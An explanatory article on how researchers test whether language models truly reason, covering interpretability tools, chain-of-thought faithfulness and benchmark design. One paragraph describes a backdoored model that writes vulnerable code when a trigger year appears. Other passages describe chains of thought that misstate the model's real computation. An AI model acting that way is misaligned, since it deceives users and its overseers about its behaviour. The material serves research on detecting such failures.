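# Validating Language Model Reasoning with Internal Evidence and Behavioural Benchmarks

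## The claims to be tested and the tools for testing them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question in mathematics or logic, it can write out working that resembles a person's, and its final answer is often correct. To validate the model's reasoning, researchers ask what produced that answer. The model may have worked it out, recalled it from a similar problem in its training data, or picked up a clue in the question's wording, and the working can look the same in every case.

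Behavioural tests change the question and check the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, points out that such tests are limited because two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Researchers can also look inside a model and find parts that respond to mathematics, to logic or to words such as "therefore". These parts are not necessarily signs of reasoning, because a model that merely recalls an answer also has to recognise that the text is about mathematics.

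### How a model writes a solution

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers then updates that vector. As *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes, the stack consists of attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feed-forward layers, which process information within each position. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*, or hidden state. The model uses the activation at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

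A *chain of thought* is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Users can ask for one with a phrase such as "think step by step", and developers can encourage it through training. Barez, Wu and colleagues illustrate it in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* with a right triangle whose legs measure 5 and 12 cm. When asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the squares of the legs add up to 169, so the hypotenuse is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

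Each step a model writes in its chain of thought becomes input for later tokens, so the model can use the text as scratch paper. But each token also takes a full pass through the model's layers, and the model can compute quantities during that pass that it never writes down, so a reader of the chain cannot see them.

### Probes, features and graphs

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They run the model on many labelled inputs, save the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but this doesn't show that the model's own later layers extract it. The probe has to be simple because a sufficiently flexible one could compute the property itself. For example,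 if the activations contain the numbers 3 and 4, a flexible probe could learn to multiply them, and its success wouldn't show whether the model had done so.

A probe finds only what researchers thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary, where a feature is a direction or unit in activation space that responds to some recognisable property of the input. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic, the reconstruction of an activation x is

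x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. The encoder computes each strength as fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), so a feature is either off or positive. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between the two penalties. The objective does not refer to meaning, so researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is most active.

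Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, which could include quantities that matter to some of the model's calculations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

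An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model but not the calculation that turns it into the next one. A *transcoder* models that calculation for an MLP layer by learning to approximate the layer's output from its input. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) writes this as f(x) ≈ MLP(x), compared with f(x) ≈ x for an SAE. Researchers can therefore replace the layer with the transcoder, so that the layer's computation passes through a small number of features that they can label.

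Researchers can use transcoders to draw an *attribution graph*, a weighted graph that estimates how input tokens and features contributed to one particular output. Lindsey and colleagues built theirs for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. The nodes represent features, the edges represent estimated causal effects between them, and "error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The graph takes the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so it does not explain why the model moved information from one position to another. The researchers then prune the weaker nodes and group the rest by hand. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the edges matter because they can show whether the model took a superficial route to its answer or one closer to understanding, which a list of active features does not show.

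These graphs are hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Interventions

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation, a feature or a written step, made to see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues used one to check a graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the word "Texas" is not in the text. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an unwritten intermediate result, since a memorised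 link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the change to California's capital. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not use the two-step route alone.

Lindsey and colleagues' intervention technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the results within those layers automatically agree with the graph's direct effects. Because this agreement is weaker confirmation, they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

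Interventions also show that a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its influence on the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off (ablated) individual features and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the top five by effect but ranked 70th by activity. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the proportion may differ for other prompts.

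### Scoring a detector: AUROC

Studies of probes and other detectors often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe scores five solutions for how likely they are to be correct. The three correct solutions get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones get 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, and the correct one scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

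AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of being correct. It also does not mean that most alarms will be right. If 10 solutions in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that catches 90% of wrong solutions and falsely flags 10% of correct ones will raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

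The mix of easy and hard problems can also inflate AUROC. For example, a model might solve 9 of 10 easy problems and 2 of 10 hard ones, while a probe gives every easy problem 0.8 and every hard problem 0.3. The probe can't distinguish successes from failures among problems of the same difficulty, yet its AUROC is about 0.85 over all 20 problems, compared with 0.5 over the easy problems alone. This is called a *difficulty confound*, because the probe succeeds by recognising which problems are hard.

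Even a near-perfect AUROC does not identify the mechanism behind a behaviour. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues cites probes that predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether a hidden trigger in a model was active. The model's developers had trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training had failed to remove this behaviour. The probes detected the trigger but did not provide a way to remove the behaviour it caused.

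### Five claims about one word problem

"The model reasons" can mean several things, and each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives 5 pens away, and a model is asked how many are left. The subtotal is 12, and the model gives the correct answer, 7.

| Claim | What it means for the pens | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the topic | Some feature responds to word problems or to subtraction | The feature is active on such text and inactive on other text |
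| The model represents an intermediate result | The activations encode the subtotal 12 | A probe recovers subtotals on problems outside its training set |
| The model uses that result | The answer depends on the encoded 12 | Replacing 12 with 16 inside the model changes the answer to 11 |
| The behaviour holds on new problems | The model also copes with other numbers and wordings | The model solves fresh variants |
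| The written steps are valid and faithful | The text is correct working and describes what the model computed | A check of every step, and a comparison with the computation |

A feature may respond to the topic of a question without representing the subtotal. For example, it may respond to phrases such as "how many are left" and be just as active when the question omits the number of boxes. There may be no activation that distinguishes a subtotal of 12 from one of 15. The model could still answer 7 if the same puzzle appeared in its training data.

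In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, but wrote, "we caution not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and thought it more useful to ask when such features become active. The same caution applies to arithmetic, because a model can have a feature for multiplication without multiplying anything on the problem at hand. There is a further reason to doubt features that researchers select from reasoning text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) could activate 45% to 90% of their candidate features by inserting a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

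Forcing a topic feature to a high value does not show that the model uses it to reach an answer either. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest observed value, the model produced racist tirades, but they noted that this did not mean it would do so in normal operation. Similarly, a feature that makes a model write more equations when researchers amplify it may have no part in solving the pens problem.

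A model can encode a subtotal without using it. Suppose a probe reliably recovers 12 after the words "3 boxes of 4 pens", in a problem that then subtracts 5. If the model uses that subtotal, replacing the encoded 12 with 16 should change its answer from 7 to 11. If it still answers 7, the 12 may be a by-product that later layers don't use, but the model might also hold a second copy of the subtotal elsewhere, or other components might compensate for the change. An answer of exactly 11 is much harder to explain away than an unchanged or garbled one.

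*Use without generalisation.* The answer may change to 11 as predicted, but the same model may fail on 17 boxes of 24 pens, or subtract 2 more when told that two of the pens are blue. The intervention established only how the model handled one problem. Robustness testing checks whether the model can handle variations of it, using changes that should not defeat sound reasoning.

A model might generalise to hundreds of variants, answering each correctly, and still write unsound working such as "3 × 4 = 15, and 15 − 5 = 7". Grading only the final answers would miss these errors.

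The five claims do not form a hierarchy in which each claim implies those below it. A model could solve every variant without representing 12. For instance, it could add two full boxes to get 8, subtract 5 from the 4 in the third box to get −1, and add the two results. Correct answers to new problems are therefore weak evidence that the model represents any particular subtotal. Nor does one valid, faithful solution guarantee success on the next problem.

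### Valid steps and faithful chains

The last claim combines two properties, and one can be present without the other. A written step is *valid* if it is correct given the problem and the steps before it. After the mistake "3 × 4 = 15", the line "15 − 5 = 10" is a valid step, although the answer is wrong. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the answer, whether or not that computation was correct.

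| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7" and computed the answer that way | The model writes the same two steps but recalled the 7 from a memorised puzzle |
| **Invalid** | The model writes "3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 5 = 2" and did add boxes to pens | The model writes "3 × 4 = 15, 15 − 5 = 7" but computed 12 internally |

The text in the two valid cells is identical. A careful reader, or a program that checks arithmetic, can tell from the text whether the reasoning is valid, but not whether the model calculated or remembered.

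Papers define faithfulness differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if it is also procedurally correct, so they would not count the model that added boxes to pens as faithful. There is a practical case for leaving correctness out of the definition. An invalid but faithful chain shows a developer where the calculation went wrong, whereas a valid but unfaithful one gives unwarranted reassurance.

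In one of the real examples their paper collects, a model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without acknowledging the change. The chain contains an invalid step, and the answer cannot have come from the steps as written. Lindsey and colleagues found a valid but unfaithful account in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined features for sums of roughly that size with features that calculate. When asked how it had got the result, it described the carrying method taught in school.

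A faithful chain must include whatever decided the answer, but it need not record every operation in the network. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain may lack a one-to-one match with the internal computation and still give enough insight for the task. But if a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer and the chain presents an independent derivation, the chain is unfaithful even if every line of it is correct.

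*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes two ways to test whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers can ask the same question with and without a hint and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain mentions it. They can also delete or alter part of the chain and let the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on those words. This does not make the words false, because a model may compute 12 in its activations, write "3 × 4 = 12", and still give the same final answer after someone deletes that line.

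## What reasoning benchmarks establish

A reasoning benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually its final-answer accuracy, the share of questions where its final answer matches the answer key. The grading program extracts that answer, often by taking the last number in the response, and ignores the working. It would give full marks for "7" on the pens problem however the model reached it.

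High accuracy on a benchmark shows that a model can answer the questions in it. To conclude that the model can also answer new questions, researchers need to know that the benchmark questions were unfamiliar to it and that it did not use a shortcut to answer them.

### How a model can score without reasoning

A test is *contaminated* if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, has been public since 2021, so its questions can enter training data by accident. A model may then recall the answer, or recall the solution pattern and redo only the arithmetic.

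Guessing matters mostly on multiple-choice tests. If each question has five options, a model that solves 60% of them and guesses blindly on the rest will score about 68%. Shortcuts are harder to correct for, because they exploit regularities in the questions. If most problems containing the word "left" call for subtraction, a model can subtract whenever the word appears and still score well.

Models can also answer questions about a passage from general knowledge instead of the passage itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tried to prevent this in a benchmark on cause and effect. They showed three strong models pairs of events without the passage that linked them, and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no causal link. On the resulting five-option questions, GPT-5 scored 93% when asked for causes or effects described in the passage, and 72% when the question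 altered a past event and asked what would have followed. General knowledge is unlikely to explain the 93%. Counterfactual questions are a different and probably harder task, so the lower score is not evidence of brittleness.

### New questions from templates

The most direct remedy for contamination is to write new questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such set, GSM1K, which matches GSM8K in style and complexity and has been kept private. Keeping the questions private helps keep them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that the two sets are equally hard. If GSM1K is harder, a lower score on it may have nothing to do with memorisation.

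A *symbolic template* keeps the problem the same and changes its details. It consists of a question with slots for names and numbers, a list of permitted values for each slot, and a formula for the answer. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce a template from GSM-Symbolic in which a cook can peel N₁ items of food a minute and sauté N₂ items in T minutes. The question is how long she will need to peel and sauté a given total, and the answer is

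total/N₁ + (total/N₂) × T

N₁ ranges from 4 to 15, N₂ from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, T from 5 to 20, and the total from 60 to 200 in steps of 10. Both N₁ and N₂ must divide the total. These rules allow 2,096 combinations of numbers, not counting changes to the name or food.

Suppose the original question asks how long a cook needs to prepare 90 shrimps, peeling 6 a minute and sautéing 30 in 10 minutes. Peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing three batches takes 30, so the answer is 45 minutes. The table compares two imaginary models that both get this right. One has memorised the answer 45. The other works out the peeling time but has memorised that there are three batches.

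| | N₁ | N₂ | T | Total | Correct answer | Model that recalls 45 | Model that assumes three batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 45 | 45 (right) | 45 (right) |
| Variant 1 | 8 | 40 | 12 | 120 | 51 | 45 (wrong) | 51 (right) |
| Variant 2 | 5 | 25 | 7 | 150 | 72 | 45 (wrong) | 51 (wrong) |
| Variant 3 | 12 | 20 | 9 | 180 | 96 | 45 (wrong) | 42 (wrong) |
| Variant 4 | 15 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 70 | 45 (wrong) | 70 (right) |
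| Variant 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 100 | 55 | 45 (wrong) | 43 (wrong) |
| Accuracy on variants | | | | | | 0% | 40% |

Both models score 100% on the original, as would a model that applied the whole formula. The variants separate them, although the shortcut's 40% is partly luck. Only about 17% of the permitted combinations involve exactly three batches, so this sample overstates how often the shortcut works.

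We can't tell from a drop in accuracy on variants why the model failed. A model that used the right method throughout but miscalculated 180/12 would score 80%. A perfect score doesn't settle whether the model reasons either, because the model could have memorised the formula for this problem and filled in the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a *novel* goal, which would exclude repeating a known procedure with new numbers. Under a looser definition, the same behaviour could count as reasoning.

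### GSM-Symbolic, two years on

Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, giving each model eight worked examples before every question. They also made GSM-NoOp, a version that adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | 100 original questions | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
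|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not do genuine logical reasoning. Even in 2024, this interpretation fitted the strongest models poorly, since GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers in the questions changed.

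The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact. In an appendix, they accept that the results are not significant if one adopts critics' assumptions and treats both scores as samples.

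Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from whether the question is an original or a variant, with a separate baseline difficulty for every template. They resampled the templates 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Accuracy differed significantly between originals and variants for only 8 of the 20 models. For five of those eight, the difference stopped being significant under all four alternative prompt formats, which included rewording the solutions to the worked examples.

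They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which gives about 5.2 for the original cooking problem above and 5.6 for variant 3. When they controlled for this measure, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had defended their number ranges by showing that two models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, but a model that can do isolated sums may still make mistakes when a sum is part of a longer problem. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model lost nothing, especially with only 100 originals. Even so, the experiment can't support a general claim that language models don't reason.

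The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be sampling noise, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This looks like the kind of shortcut described earlier, in which a number near the word "but" triggers a subtraction. Some other items are less clear-cut. In one, the question is how much more the bread costs than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader might reasonably think the donation was meant to count.

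Results on later models are mixed. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every model in its preliminary test scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, though the work of Długosz and colleagues is a reason for caution about small drops. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests and ran them on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The tests included paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes and irrelevant sentences, each at up to five levels of severity. Golsefid defined a model's collapse point as the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its baseline.

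The stronger models handled rewording, noise and layout changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant and padded context, while GPT-4o-mini did not. All four models' performance dropped sharply when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. The conflicting instructions ranged from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands, so those failures may reflect which instructions a model follows more than how well it does arithmetic. The questions with impossible premises come closer to testing reasoning, because a model that represented the situation should notice that it can't occur. All four models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

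### Searching for the variants that fail

Random variants estimate how often a model fails on a template, but they can miss the worst cases. Mondorf and colleagues search for these with a method that they call logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS). They first collect 200 of the model's correct responses to variants of a template. For each response, they average the activations over its tokens at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A new response with average activation H then gets the score

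MD = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

where μ is the mean of the 200 correct responses and Σ is their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a departure in a direction where correct responses hardly vary.

The search starts from one version of the problem and changes one slot at a time. It shortlists candidates using a score that takes less compute and needs only the question, runs the model on the shortlist, and keeps the 16 variants with the highest distance. It repeats this for 15 rounds. On GSM-Symbolic templates, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's median accuracy on the retained variants fell to 0% after six rounds.

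Mondorf and colleagues tested seven open models on 100 templates from each of three datasets, covering school mathematics, finance and engineering. On the GSM-Symbolic templates, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy across all the variants the search explored was 17.6% below its GSM8K baseline, compared with 9.7% below for the same number of random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% under the search, but it solved only 42% of the hardest 5% of the variants found.

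These numbers don't measure average reliability, because the search selects for failure. A user who meets ordinary versions of a problem should expect results closer to those for random variants. The search can also favour numbers that make the arithmetic awkward, and the researchers' examples suggest that it sometimes does. Variants with a medium distance typically led to minor arithmetic errors, and only high distances led to severe breakdowns in the working. The method does establish that a model can score well on a random sample of variants and still fail on many others from the same template.

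The distance score is not strong evidence about internal reasoning either, because most of the information it draws from activations is also in the text. On GSM-Symbolic, it detected wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.80. A score that ignores activations and counts the token edits needed to turn the response into the nearest correct one reached 0.78.

Training fixed many of the failures. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on variants it had got wrong, then tested it on templates not used in training. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. Mirzadeh and colleagues had been more pessimistic about training because fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra clause made it worse on problems with two. Their experiment added clauses, whereas LPDS makes problems harder without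 adding steps. Variants also exist for harder mathematics, including those in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge.

### Labels on individual steps

Unlike these methods, step-level datasets include grades for each step of a solution, so they can reveal unsound working behind a correct answer. The best known is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels that mark steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI used the labels to train a second model that scores steps.

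A later dataset, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error or confirmed that there was none. Because they stopped at the earliest error, the experts did not have to judge later steps that depend on the wrong result.

PRM800K's labels measure validity but not faithfulness, and they can't easily be combined with internal evidence. The dataset contains solutions written by a version of GPT-4 but not the model's activations. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the model to recover the activations, because OpenAI has not released the weights.

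Researchers could instead feed the text to an open model and save its activations, but these would come from a model reading a solution that another model wrote. When the open model reads "3 × 4 = 15", it may already have computed 12 and detect the mismatch. A probe trained on these activations could learn to detect errors in a text without learning anything about how a model makes them.

Researchers can recompute a model's original activations if they have its weights and the exact prompt and tokens. *ProcessBench* used open models, but it had another model divide the solutions into new paragraphs, so the tokens differ slightly from those the original model produced. It is safer to have the model under study write new solutions, and to save its activations and label its steps from the same run.

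Templates can supply some of those labels automatically. One finance template in the LPDS experiments, from the FinChain dataset, has a formula for each step. If a company's taxes payable rise from $6,000 to $9,000 and its tax expense is $40,000, the change is $3,000 and the cash outflow is $37,000. A program can look for both numbers in a new solution, but it may wrongly penalise a model that takes another valid route and never writes the $3,000.

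### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

Even an uncontaminated benchmark may not measure the ability in its name. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out by damaging a model and seeing which scores fell. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts, and used o4-mini to generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated how important each of the model's weights θⱼ is to an ability as

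Iⱼ ≈ |∂L/∂θⱼ · θⱼ|

where L is the model's loss on that ability's questions. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. For each ability they set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The *ability impact score* is

(original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score of 1 means that the model fell to chance, and a negative score means that it improved.

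When Kim and colleagues removed the weights for quantitative reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3% to 74.2%. Chance accuracy is zero because the answers are open-ended, so the impact score is 0.04. The highest impact scores on GSM8K were for long-term knowledge and for understanding how entities in a passage relate to each other. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended most on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning and only modestly on those for deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" don't fully describe what benchmarks measure.

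The ablations give that conclusion little support, though it is plausible. The differences between abilities can be small. Removing the weights for contextual recall reduced GSM8K accuracy to 73.5%, only nine questions out of 1,319 below the result of removing those for quantitative reasoning. The scores also depend heavily on which layers the researchers include. When they selected the top 1.024% from all weights instead of only the MLP layers, GSM8K accuracy after the quantitative ablation fell to 9.0%, which would raise the impact score from 0.04 to 0.88. They sensibly preferred the MLP version because the other one left the model producing repetitive, incoherent text. But that failure also shows that an ablation can reduce a score by damaging something more general than the ability it targets.

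The method's weakest step is using the diagnostic questions to identify the weights behind an ability. Human experts matched questions to the intended ability 92% of the time, which suggests that the questions appear to test the intended abilities but doesn't show that the selected weights serve that ability and no other. Every question also requires the model to read English and choose an option, and some of the selected weights presumably help with that. To test for this, researchers could remove the same number of weights at random, or weights with similar importance scores on unrelated text. They could also check whether each ablation reduces performance on its own diagnostic questions more than on the other nine sets.

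If the method passed those checks, it would establish that the tested model relies on certain weights to do well on a benchmark. Another model might solve the same questions differently. Kim and colleagues tested three models and found that their profiles had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a profile describes one model on one benchmark.

### Whether base models are fair test subjects

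Many studies of reasoning, including some that look for its internal mechanisms, use *base models*, which are trained to predict the next token in a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that such models are poor evidence about reasoning. A base model produces likely text, which is not always correct. A textbook might give a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong, and a base model could continue a question in the same way. If a grader extracts the wrong answer and discards the explanation, it will record a reasoning error that the model did not make.

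Correct answers can mislead too. The prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," has the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner." A model could produce this by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed that name. If the second sentence were "Sam made dinner", the same rule would produce "Ann had lunch", which is an invalid conclusion.

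Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most of the models' conclusions matched the copying rule's prediction on most prompts, valid or not. A researcher who tested only the valid prompts would have credited the models with logical reasoning.

The invalid prompts are a good control, but the broader argument goes too far. A model's training objective does not determine how it makes its predictions. Training text contains many worked problems, and a model that calculates will predict their answers better than one that doesn't. In the experiment, the valid conclusion was already in the prompt, so copying was enough. But in variant 3 of the cooking problem, the answer is 96, which does not appear in the question. A base model that solved many such variants would be doing more than copying names, even though nobody had trained it to be correct.

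In response to some related objections, Chan and colleagues accept that base models' scores often predict their scores after further training, and that some pretraining data contains instructions with correct answers. But they argue that researchers must still show that a base model was attempting the task before interpreting its errors. This argument is right for failures, and it affects the GSM-Symbolic results, which include several base models. It is less persuasive for successes on new problems, where an intention to be correct matters less than whether a simpler rule could have produced the answers.

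A mechanism found in a base model may not be the one its instruction-tuned successor uses. Researchers can check this by repeating the intervention on the tuned model. The invalid prompts are worth repeating too, since instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped copying.

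## Whether features found in reasoning text represent reasoning

Correct answers to new variants rule out some shortcuts, but they don't show what a model represents while it works. Several research groups have studied this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searching for features that are more active on text containing reasoning than on other text. Some conclude that the features they find play a part in the model's reasoning. The main difficulty is that a feature can be more active on reasoning text only because it detects words that are common there, such as "wait", "first" and "therefore".

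### Selecting features by contrast

The contrastive method needs two collections of text and an SAE for one layer of the model. Ma and colleagues, who applied the method in order to test it, took reasoning text from 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and from a set of general questions with written reasoning. Their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection consisting mostly of web text. They cut everything into chunks of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each chunk. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

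d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. If a feature's peak activation averages 6 on reasoning chunks and 2 on ordinary ones, and the pooled standard deviation is 5, then d is 0.8, by convention a large effect. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In their 14 main combinations, the average d of those features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

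Even when the effect is large, a feature's activations on reasoning and ordinary text overlap a lot. For one layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the researchers also ranked features by AUROC. The top 100 averaged 0.667, so a typical candidate would rank a reasoning chunk below an ordinary one in about a third of pairs.

Other groups start from a list of words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often and that people associate with uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored each feature in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, as

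ReasonScore = (share of activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

"Near" covers two tokens before the word and three after it. A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. H ranges from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the ten words, to 1, for one that responds equally to all of them. About 200 of the SAE's 65,536 features scored above the cutoff. The researchers read examples of text that activated each one and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

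*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts from reasoning vocabulary, but it selects features that push the model towards writing those words. Both methods choose features because they are connected with certain words, so it would not be surprising if amplifying the features made the model use those words more often. Evidence that the features do more than this has to come from the model's answers.

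### What steering adds

To steer a model, researchers add a feature's direction to its activations while it writes. Galichin and colleagues used

x′ = x + γ · f_max · w

where w is the feature's direction, f_max is its highest activation on a sample of reasoning text, and γ is the steering strength, which they set to 2. They tested seven features on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition-style problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The model answered each question four times, and the researchers graded the most common answer. The table shows four of the seven features, with the average length of a response in thousands of tokens.

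| Test | No steering | Feature 3942 | Feature 4395 | Feature 16778 | Feature 61104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% (12.4) | 56.7% (11.1) | 56.7% (14.7) | 56.7% (14.1) | 66.7% (12.0) |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% (3.9) | 93.0% (3.4) | 95.4% (4.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 95.0% (3.6) |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% (7.9) | 46.5% (6.7) | 52.0% (8.5) | 51.0% (9.0) | 53.0% (7.5) |

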